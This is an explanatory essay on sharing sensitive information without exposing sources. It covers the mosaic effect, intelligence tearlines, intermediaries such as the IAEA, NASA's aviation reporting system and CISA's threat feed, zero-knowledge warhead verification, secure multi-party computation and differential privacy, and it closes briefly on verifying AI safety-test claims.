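The forum could delete the feature from the warning and bring the outsider's odds of guessing the source back to one in six. But if the flaw is in that feature, only one other firm needs to look for it. Suppose a search takes an engineer 20 days. Deleting the feature would raise the total from 20 days at one firm to 100 days across five, four of which would find nothing. After a few such warnings, firms may stop searching.

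Several reports can together identify an unnamed sender even when each seems safe to release, for example when three warnings each include one detail about the sender. This is often called the mosaic effect.

| Detail in the warning | Firms that fit |
|---|---|
| The sender sells to hospitals | A, B, C |
| The sender uses a certain cloud provider | A, B, D |
| The sender had an outage in March | A, C, D |

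Each warning alone fits three firms, any two together fit two, and all three together fit only firm A. An officer who approved each warning separately would have seen the same acceptable one-in-three risk each time.

The table assumes that readers know the same firm sent all three warnings. A forum that gives each member a permanent pseudonym tells them exactly that, and the phrase "reliable source" became a kind of pseudonym too. Dropping the pseudonym protects A less than one might expect. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that one firm sent all three warnings or that the forum received each from a firm chosen at random. A single random firm would fit all three details one time in six, while three firms chosen separately would fit them one time in eight. The fit therefore raises the chance of a single sender from one half to 4/7. If there were separate senders, A would still have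 a one in three chance of having sent the first warning, so its total chance is

$$\frac{4}{7} + \frac{3}{7}\times\frac{1}{3} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%.$$

An officer can compare a new report with everything already released, but can't know what other organisations will publish next year or what a reader has learned privately. Adding random noise, as in differential privacy, can limit what readers learn from a series of statistics, but a warning about one flaw has no average to add noise to.

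The danger is greatest for people who live among those they report on. According to a 2025 commentary published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, intelligence about organised crime can reveal how an agency obtained it, and so identify an informant even after the agency has removed the name. Criminals can also threaten the informant's family, which makes exposure far more harmful than a firm's embarrassment over a security flaw.

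### The case for wider sharing after September 2001

The mosaic effect also helps people trying to prevent an attack. Three fragments that each fit many suspects may together fit only one, if someone sees all three. The 9/11 Commission found that American agencies had failed to combine the information they held. According to *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022), the commission blamed structures, procedures and human factors that kept agencies from sharing with one another and with allies. The commission recommended a national intelligence director who would set rules for sharing, and Congress created the post, though with less authority than it wanted.

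The tearline was one way to put this advice into practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* linked the 2012 rules to the 2004 intelligence reform law. An earlier directive from the Director of Central Intelligence had recommended tearlines to reach more readers. Agencies also used the originator control (ORCON) marking less. The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018) reproduces a 2006 internal NSA note attributing a 75% increase in the dissemination of counterterrorism reports to avoiding the marking. The figure does not show that anyone used the reports to stop an attack.

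Corbett, a former British intelligence officer, and Danoy, a former American one, think intelligence sharing with allies is still far from adequate. American agencies generally have seven working days to answer a request to release intelligence to a foreign partner, which is long enough to discourage analysts from asking. Cautious agencies can also read the rules as permission to mark everything NOFORN, which means no foreigner may see it. Corbett and Danoy cite Ukraine as proof that sharing can increase quickly when leaders want it to. Their study draws partly on interviews with former senior American officials, all of whom strongly favoured sharing with allies, so it is a better guide to the obstacles than to the risks.

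People who protect sources can reply that each additional reader might expose the source. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then 1% with 10 readers, about 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. The harm from a leak may also outweigh the value of the report, because it ends all later warnings from that source. This is a reason to give the full report to ten people and a tearline to a thousand, as long as the tearline does not identify the source.

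Actual leaks support part of each argument. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American army analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables that she could read on a shared military network. The NSA's note about its 75% increase is public only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied the agency's files. Information can also leak through an ally's communications. From January to June 1942, the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo. Hinsley noted that this improved Rommel's intelligence about the British.

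But restricting access does not stop a determined insider. John Cairncross passed decrypts to the Soviet Union while working at Bletchley Park under some of the strictest secrecy rules of the war.

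## Confidential intermediaries

A tearline reaches people who need a warning but gives them little reason to believe the warning. The full report might persuade them, but it might also expose the source. A confidential intermediary can ease this problem by reading the full report and telling others only its own conclusions. The sender has to trust the intermediary to keep the secret, and the recipients have to trust its judgement.

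### Telling an organisation instead of everyone

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson apply this idea to governments that know another state has broken an international rule. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials knew that publishing the evidence would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they withheld it.

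Carnegie and Carson doubt that a sanitised accusation would solve the problem, because it would be less convincing and would lack details that a court or inspector needs. Showing the raw evidence only to friendly governments doesn't persuade enough countries. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

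A government can also share information with an organisation that can keep it secret. The government briefs a few of the organisation's vetted officials, who store the material where most of their colleagues can't read it. The organisation's experts compare it with other information and, if they have the power, send inspectors to check. The organisation then announces its conclusion, along with any evidence its own staff have gathered, but keeps the government's material secret.

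A government can benefit from confiding in an intermediary that might leak. Suppose the government gains 4 if other states act against a violator and loses 10 if its source is exposed. Publishing everything persuades the other states but leaves the government 6 worse off. A sanitised accusation that protects the source but persuades them only one time in ten is worth 0.4 on average. If the intermediary's verdict would persuade them 70% of the time, confiding in it is worth 2.8 minus ten times the chance of a leak. Confiding is therefore the best option if that chance is below 24%.

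One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The systems were still useful because they kept out nearly everyone else. Carnegie and Carson found leaks were rare at the organisations they studied, but this finding rests partly on interviews with practitioners, who may not know of every leak.

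### Intelligence for the Atomic Energy Agency

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites the IAEA had never inspected. The agency then became more willing to use intelligence from its members and better able to protect it. Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence given to the agency and examined every case of nuclear proliferation they could identify. They concluded that the stronger protections led governments to share more intelligence and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

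The evidence is more limited than "every case" suggests. The book version has histories of 14 countries, and eight of them, including those of Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, end by 1991. Syria's begins in 2000. Only the histories of Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan cover the years both before and after the reforms. Comparing so few countries can suggest the direction of an effect but can't measure its size precisely.

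A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effects of the reforms from those of other changes. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the end of the Cold War made reform at the IAEA politically possible. It may also have made governments more willing to share intelligence and left some countries without a superpower's protection, so both results might have appeared without the reforms. The discovery of Iraq's programme gave governments another reason to share. The number of suspected facilities may have fallen because countries built fewer or because they hid them better, perhaps knowing that the agency now received intelligence.

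The case of North Korea shows the process more directly. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's own samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The United States gave the agency satellite images of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the agency showed images to its governing board in a closed session. The board called for access to the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The intelligence had helped persuade the board, but the board could not make North Korea comply.

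### Trade, war crimes and investment

Carnegie and Carson's book extends the argument to three other fields. In trade disputes, the secrets belong to firms. When the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly supporting its shipbuilders, South Korea refused to reveal their input costs, saying rivals would benefit. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting its firms or hiding a violation. Carnegie and Carson report that after the World Trade Organization tightened its confidentiality rules, governments submitted more sensitive business information, and trade grew in industries where such information is common.

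In the mid-1990s, the United States helped set up and fund a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but refused to share intelligence linking top leaders to atrocities. The chief prosecutor complained that the lack of evidence would prevent indictments. Carnegie and Carson argue that tribunals secure more indictments and arrests when they can use intelligence.

The third field is investment. ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and governments, weakened its confidentiality system after leaks and a crisis of legitimacy. Carnegie and Carson can therefore study a change in the opposite direction, through how much of each case file became public and what kinds of cases the centre received.

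Evidence from four fields is more convincing than evidence from one, since the end of the Cold War is unlikely to explain changes in trade disputes. But states may strengthen a confidentiality system when they have already decided to cooperate more, and both the decision and the stronger system would then lead them to share more.

### Who chooses what the organisation sees

Carnegie and Carson accept that their solution gives power to the states with the best intelligence. They expect governments to report on rivals and protect themselves and their friends, and outsiders usually can't see what a government has kept back. Suppose ten states are breaking a treaty, five of them friends of a well-informed government and five its rivals. Without intelligence, the inspectors would catch one in each group. If the government's intelligence lets them catch four rivals and still only one friend, they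 catch five violators instead of two. Every finding is correct, but anyone who counts them will think that the rivals cheat four times as often as the friends.

Carnegie and Carson reply that an organisation can be known for assessing information fairly even if the supply is unbalanced. It can also reject claims it doesn't believe, and they found cases where organisations did. This protects the innocent from false accusations, but catching the four friends who are still cheating requires information that the well-informed government doesn't control. States rarely let international bodies gather intelligence themselves, partly because of the expense and partly because each fears becoming the target.

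The accused may also be unable to see the evidence. In the 2000s, the IAEA questioned Iran about documents from other governments that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The agency reported in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies, which made the charge of forgery harder to settle.

Under a rule of the Yugoslavia tribunal, the prosecutor could accept information in confidence and use it only to look for new evidence. The original information and its source stayed secret unless the supplier agreed to release them. Even then, the prosecutor had to show the information to the accused before using it in court. If an intercepted call led investigators to a mass grave, for example, the court could consider what they found there without hearing the call.

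Inspectors can use intelligence in the same way if they can get to the site. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) argues that intelligence services and inspectors complement each other, because the services are better at finding the first signs of cheating and inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. He considers this sharing critical to arms control, despite the risks to both. One risk to inspectors is that a government may use them as cover for its own spying.

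### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 with sweeping rights to inspect sites in Iraq, but without an intelligence service. Governments lent it many of its experts. The United States flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq for it, and Israeli analysts helped interpret the photographs. UNSCOM needed the help because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment and moving them before inspections.

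From 1996, inspectors also took radio scanners into Iraq to listen for orders to move the hidden material. They relied on the United States, Britain and Israel to interpret the recordings, and the United States took over the operation in 1998. Some of the organisations that hid the material also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help an air force locate him as well as help inspectors find documents.

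In December 1998 the inspectors left Iraq, and the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. Their targets included the security organisations that UNSCOM had been studying. American newspapers reported the eavesdropping the next month. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. Its head, Richard Butler, denied that he had allowed spying for any purpose other than disarmament. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States had pressed inspectors to gather information outside their mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts.

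UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, which employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should get none in return. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM long before the spying became public, so it might have kept inspectors out anyway, but the reports of spying gave it a much better excuse.

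Blix's rule has a disadvantage for governments that supply intelligence. If inspectors search a site and find nothing, the government may never learn whether its source was wrong or Iraq had moved the material in time. It would then have less reason to keep sharing intelligence.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

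The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. It chose NASA because NASA knew aviation well and had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it.

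Each report has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it to the reporter, so NASA no longer has the name. They also remove the names of people and companies and delete or generalise dates, times and other details that could reveal who wrote the report. The rest goes into a public database, and the analysts send an alert if they see an urgent hazard.

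The returned strip is also the reporter's proof for claiming immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record the violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years;
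- the reporter sent the report within ten days.

Federal rules also bar the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

The immunity gives pilots a personal reason to report. Suppose the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering a mistake without the pilot's help, and would suspend the pilot if it did. Confessing to the FAA without immunity would raise the chance of suspension from 5% to 100%, while reporting to NASA would reduce it to zero. The incentive is strongest for mistakes that the FAA is likely to notice, such as flying at the wrong altitude, so these are probably overrepresented in the reports.

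NASA has received more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The programme's effect on accidents is hard to establish. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems, training and aircraft have also improved, and there is no comparable group of pilots who lacked the programme. NASA cautions that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is, because people choose whether to report. The best evidence of the programme's value comes from individual hazards that somebody fixed after an alert.

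### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

Firms in one industry can pool their warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre. The American government encouraged industries to set up such centres in 1998, and the financial industry opened one the following year. A bank that finds a fake login page can send the address to the centre, which can remove the bank's name and warn the other members. The Frontier Model Forum now does something similar for several AI developers. A centre also reduces the number of agreements needed, since 20 banks would need 190 to share directly with each other but only 20 to share through a centre.

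The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risks of sharing. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), it protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that information they give the government is exempt from freedom of information requests, and that sharing it does not waive legal privilege. The Act also restricts how regulators may use this information. Before sharing, firms must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

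These protections cover the sharing itself. A firm whose carelessness let attackers in can still face a lawsuit over the breach.

#### The government's automated feed

In 2016, the cybersecurity agency CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets computers exchange technical signs of attacks, called indicators, as soon as someone reports them. CISA can reveal a contributor's identity to other federal bodies only with the contributor's consent. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

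| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 105 |

One federal agency, which had supplied about nine million indicators, accounted for most of the fall in 2022. It stopped sharing them because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. Most of the recovery in 2024 also came from one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied more than eight million indicators. Without it, the total would have been below 2.3 million.

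The inspector general blamed the decline in participation partly on CISA's failure to recruit and keep members. The Act was in force throughout the decline, so legal protection alone was not enough to make firms take part. Firms that only read the feed receive the same indicators as firms that spend money to supply them, so they have little reason to contribute.

The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value. One address that attackers still use might do more to stop an intrusion than ten million they have abandoned. An earlier report, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. For the 2025 review, the inspector general approached 135 participants, but only 10 gave their views. Those 10 called the service useful, though satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month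 to run.

#### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

The Act will lapse after 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, and it lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February, President Trump signed a renewal that lasted until the end of September and covered the earlier gaps, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The current extension is part of a stopgap funding law that he signed on 3 September, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports.

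A longer renewal has support in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants to add a provision barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that business groups asked Congress in early November to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill.

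The uncertainty seems to have had only a modest effect on firms that already share. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though he thought the lack of one might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The alliance's members had already built their systems and relationships, so they are probably the firms least likely to stop.

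Industry associations are more worried. They told House leaders in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). They were lobbying for an extension, so they had reason to stress the danger.

### How the designs compare

| Intermediary | Who holds the raw data | Who can compel its release | What the contributor gets back | Who can check the intermediary |
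|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A few agency staff and the government that supplied it | No national court, since the agency's archives have legal immunity | A credible investigation of a suspected violator | Its governing board, which may not see the intelligence |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA, but it returns the reporter's name | A court could obtain only the anonymous record, except for accidents and crimes | Protection from a penalty, and safety alerts | The FAA, which funds it, and anyone who searches the database |
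| Industry sharing centre | The centre and members who receive the report | A court, in some circumstances | Warnings from other members | Its members |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | CISA, while participants receive the indicators | Congress and inspectors general, but not the public through freedom of information law | Other participants' indicators, and legal protection while the Act is in force | Inspectors general and Congress |

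NASA gives its sources the strongest protection because it no longer has their names and so can't reveal them. The IAEA can't easily do the same. An analyst can understand a near miss without knowing which pilot reported it, but the reliability of a claim about a secret nuclear site may depend on who made it and how they knew. The IAEA therefore has to keep the details that would do the most harm if they leaked.

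NASA also gives pilots a reason to contribute, because they receive immunity only if they file a report. Firms can often read a shared feed without adding to it. A sharing centre could copy part of NASA's arrangement by giving its fastest warnings only to members that contribute, but this would leave some firms exposed to attacks the centre knew about. Members might also send in many worthless reports to keep their access.

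An intermediary is hardest for outsiders to check when it holds other people's secrets. The inspector general could count CISA's indicators and publish the result, which made the fall in participation public. Publishing a count of the intelligence governments give the IAEA could reveal which governments were supplying it and whom they were watching. The IAEA could let an auditor read its files in confidence, but governments would then have to trust the auditor too. Cryptography can sometimes remove the need for a trusted reader, but only for statements precise enough for a computer to check.

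## Proving a fact without showing the underlying data

Like country 2 in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a country that complies with a treaty may turn inspectors away because they could find its weak points. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

### When inspection makes an agreement possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could arm in secret and another monitors it. Inspections must be good enough at catching cheating to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would do better to break the agreement and attack. An agreement that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions.

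Suppose the inspected country gains 10 by arming in secret and loses 5 if inspectors catch it. It will not cheat if the chance of being caught is at least two-thirds. The agreement is worth 24 to the inspecting country. More intrusive inspections catch more cheating, but they also reveal more about the bases, which makes an attack more valuable. If an attack is worth 30 times the chance of catching a cheat, the inspecting country keeps the agreement as long as that chance is no higher than 80%. Any inspections that catch between 67% and 80% of cheating will therefore work. If the bases hold more secrets and an attack is worth 40 times that chance, the upper limit falls to 60%, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

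How much inspectors have to see depends on what the treaty bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Weapons work is quick, needs little space, and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more.

Coe and Vaynman found a trade-off between verifying arms limits and protecting military security in three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it thought the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept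 limits without them. The most successful interwar agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

These cases show that the trade-off mattered, but a failed negotiation usually has several causes. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal.

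*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that small satellites and artificial intelligence can improve espionage as well as treaty monitoring, so better sensors do not necessarily help. An instrument would be more useful if it revealed only the information needed to verify the treaty.

### Information barriers

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads, and inspectors want to verify that the sealed containers hold warheads. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its readings would also reveal secrets of the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the readings, keeps them inside, and displays only "pass" or "fail".

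A device that verifies warheads needs a criterion for passing them. It can check for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, but Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host then knows exactly which substitutes would pass. The device can instead compare each item with a reference warhead, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. This method is harder to fool, but the device must store the reference readings, which are themselves secret.

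Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes it as a portable device that checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. They tested it in 2012 on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two countries had yet to work out how to interpret its result for an unknown object in a working weapons facility.

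A 2010 exercise showed why it is hard to prove a fact without showing the underlying data. British hosts would not tell Norwegian inspectors how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals and the detector would work. The inspectors also knew too little about the building to rule out that the hosts could fake the radiation.

Both sides also have to trust the device. The host needs to be sure that it cannot leak the readings, and the inspector needs to be sure that it has no hidden switch that turns every answer into a pass. Taking the device apart after the inspection could reveal such a switch, but it might also expose the host's secrets stored inside. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that nearly thirty years of research had produced no system that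 satisfied both sides.

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit. The processor's designers in the 1970s had no reason to plant a weakness for use in warhead inspections. The prototype could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. It has not yet passed the harder test of whether a nuclear power would let a foreign inspector point it at a real weapon.

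### A warhead test that never records the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret measurement. The host fires neutrons through a warhead at detectors filled with tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, so the detectors need no electronics. The number of bubbles shows how much of the beam got through.

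Suppose a detector would collect 10,000 bubbles with nothing in the way, and 6,000 with a genuine warhead in the way. Because the 6,000 is secret, the host preloads the detector with 4,000 bubbles before the inspection and covers it so that the inspector cannot see them. The warhead adds 6,000, and the inspector counts 10,000, a number both sides agreed on in advance. The inspector learns that the item matches the preload, but not what either number was.

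Neutron counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, or 100 for an average of 10,000. If a substitute adds only 5,500, the total of 9,500 is five standard deviations below the average, which a genuine warhead would almost never produce.

The preload has to vary by chance too. If the host inserted exactly 4,000 bubbles every time, all the variation would come from the warhead, and the standard deviation of the total would be about 77. An inspector who saw enough results could estimate the standard deviation and square it to recover the warhead's secret count of 6,000.

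A dishonest host might prepare a detector with 4,500 bubbles to go with the substitute. To prevent this, the host must present two detectors, and the inspector decides at the last minute which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under test. If one detector holds 4,000 bubbles and the other 4,500, there is an even chance that the inspector will reverse the host's intended pairing, giving totals of 10,500 and 9,500. If both hold 4,500, the reference warhead's total will always be 10,500, which exposes the cheating. The chance of avoiding detection for five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

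#### What researchers have simulated and built

The evidence in the 2014 paper came from computer simulations of a set of rings used to calibrate imaging equipment. The rings contained 7.75 kg of tungsten and no nuclear material. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a set of slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), shows the two kinds of cheating they simulated, with up to 5,000 bubbles per detector. In one, lead replaced the tungsten. In the other, 543 grams of tungsten, or 7% of the total, were missing from the outer ring.

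An earlier simulation of the lead substitute, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, used 1,000 bubbles per detector. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best test missed the substitute less than 1% of the time but failed 5% of genuine items, which inspectors would have to test again.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, then built a small version. They used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium as the "warhead" and seven detectors, each with a total of about 1,200 bubbles. When the item matched the reference, the counts varied around the agreed total as chance would predict. The system clearly detected three substitutes, one with the pattern reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The result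 was less clear for a fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would produce a result that unusual about once in 77 tests, so Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter test or more repetitions.

They also calculated the odds for larger batches. If a host presents nine fakes and one reference warhead, with nine false preloads and one true one, it escapes detection only if the inspector happens to assign the true preload to the reference warhead, which has a one in ten chance. The host's chance of escaping rises to 19% if the measurement fails to detect a mismatch 10% of the time.

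*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes another design, in which the host puts a filter of undisclosed composition in the neutron beam so that the detector measures only the combined effect of the filter and the object. Inspectors compare the result with that of a reference object measured behind the same filter.

#### Objections from weapons laboratories

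Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gathered a panel to examine the 2014 proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, concluded that the test proves only that items are alike. If every container were empty, they would all match. Inspectors must therefore have another reason to believe that the reference warhead is real, and someone must guard it between inspections.

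A failed test also reveals part of the preload. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* quotes a physicist who likes this property, because a host that tampers with the preload risks exposing its own secrets. But an honest host's secrets could be exposed too. If the neutron source broke down before the measurement began, the inspector would find only the 4,000 preloaded bubbles and could subtract them from the expected total of 10,000 to work out the warhead's count. Small errors in lining up the warhead could also leak information gradually over many inspections.

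The panel thought inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, and each such test would expose some of the preload. One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector can see that something is wrong but not where. The panel was not sure that even this was safe, but it thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable and could be used with other kinds of measurement.

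### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Pooling figures is easier than inspecting warheads because figures can be encrypted. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without any of them showing its data to anyone else.

Suppose laboratories A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents last year and want to know only the total. Each splits its number into three random shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Their sums start again at 0 after 99, so A can split 4 into 31, 58 and 15, which add up to 104 and therefore count as 4.

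| Laboratory | Incidents | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 31 | 58 | 15 |
| B | 7 | 62 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 45 | 83 | 74 |
| Sum on the dial | 13 | 38 | 61 | 14 |

Each laboratory adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 113, which is 13 on the dial. B has seen only one share from A, 58, which would have been just as likely if A had reported 0 incidents or 40.

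But A, B and C can still learn something from the total. A can subtract its own 4 and learn that the others had 9 between them. If A and B share their numbers, which add up to 11, they can tell that C had 2. No encryption can prevent this, because anyone who knows the total and all but one of the numbers can calculate the last one.

The method also accepts false figures. If C enters 0 instead of 2, the others get a total of 11 and cannot tell that it is wrong. C can add its 2 back, so only C knows the true total. If an auditor checked each figure first, the laboratories would again need a trusted reader.

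#### From sugar beet to satellites

Danish farmers used secure computation in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Each farmer submitted a bid stating how much he would buy or sell at each possible price. The farmers did not want to show their bids to Danisco, the only company that processed their beet, because it could use them when it next negotiated a price. Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore each held one of the three shares into which every bid was divided, and they calculated the market price together. The bids stayed secret as long as no two of the three combined their shares. Bogetoft and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 1,200 farmers took part and that the computation took around half an hour.

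Satellite operators have the same kind of safety problem. They can predict collisions more accurately if they know one another's exact orbits, but many treat these as commercial or military secrets. According to Scientific American, the American defence research agency DARPA asked cryptographers to work on this in 2010. The magazine also says that the rules for the collision computation are public, so each operator can write its own software and need not trust anyone else's. This avoids the main difficulty with information barriers, where both sides depend on one device.

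For *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (2013), Kamm and Willemson wrote and timed a program that calculates, without revealing either orbit, the chance that two satellites will collide. They concluded that the method was feasible, but it has been slow to reach operators. A thesis by Varkel (2026) describes ShareSat, a current project, as still exploring it.

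### Adding noise to the answer

Differential privacy limits what a published answer reveals about the data behind it. Before publishing a total, the publisher adds a random number to it, so that readers cannot be sure whether any particular incident is included. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one incident can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.5 that factor is about 1.65, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that an incident was included could become at most about 62% sure of it.

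The usual noise, from what statisticians call a Laplace distribution, has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1.41}{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

If A and B now share their figures with each other, they can only estimate C's figure as 2, give or take about 3. But the noise also makes the total much less useful. It is within 6 of zero about 95% of the time, so when the published total is 13, the true number of incidents could easily be 7 or 19, and a safety official could not tell whether the year had been better or worse than the last.

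Under differential privacy, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 to a total hides only a single incident. To hide a laboratory's whole count, which might be anything from 0 to 10, the noise must be ten times larger, with a standard deviation of 28. Three laboratories would learn almost nothing from a total with that much noise. If 1,000 firms had 4,000 incidents between them, the same noise would typically change the total by less than 1%. Differential privacy therefore suits large groups better than the few companies that build the most powerful AI systems.

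The group also has to limit how often it answers the same question. If it published the total 100 times, each time with fresh noise, a reader could average the results and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.3.

Cybernetica, a company that develops secure computation, notes (2025) that differential privacy may need a trusted party to add the noise. It rates differential privacy as less suitable than secure computation for satellite collisions. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is probably right, since an operator needs to know about two particular satellites and cannot use an average.

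### Claims about AI training and testing

When an AI developer announces that its model passed a safety test, outsiders have to trust that the test took place, that the result is accurate and that customers will get the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ways of checking such claims. It estimates that developers could report their own results within a year, but that these would provide very little confidence without further checks.

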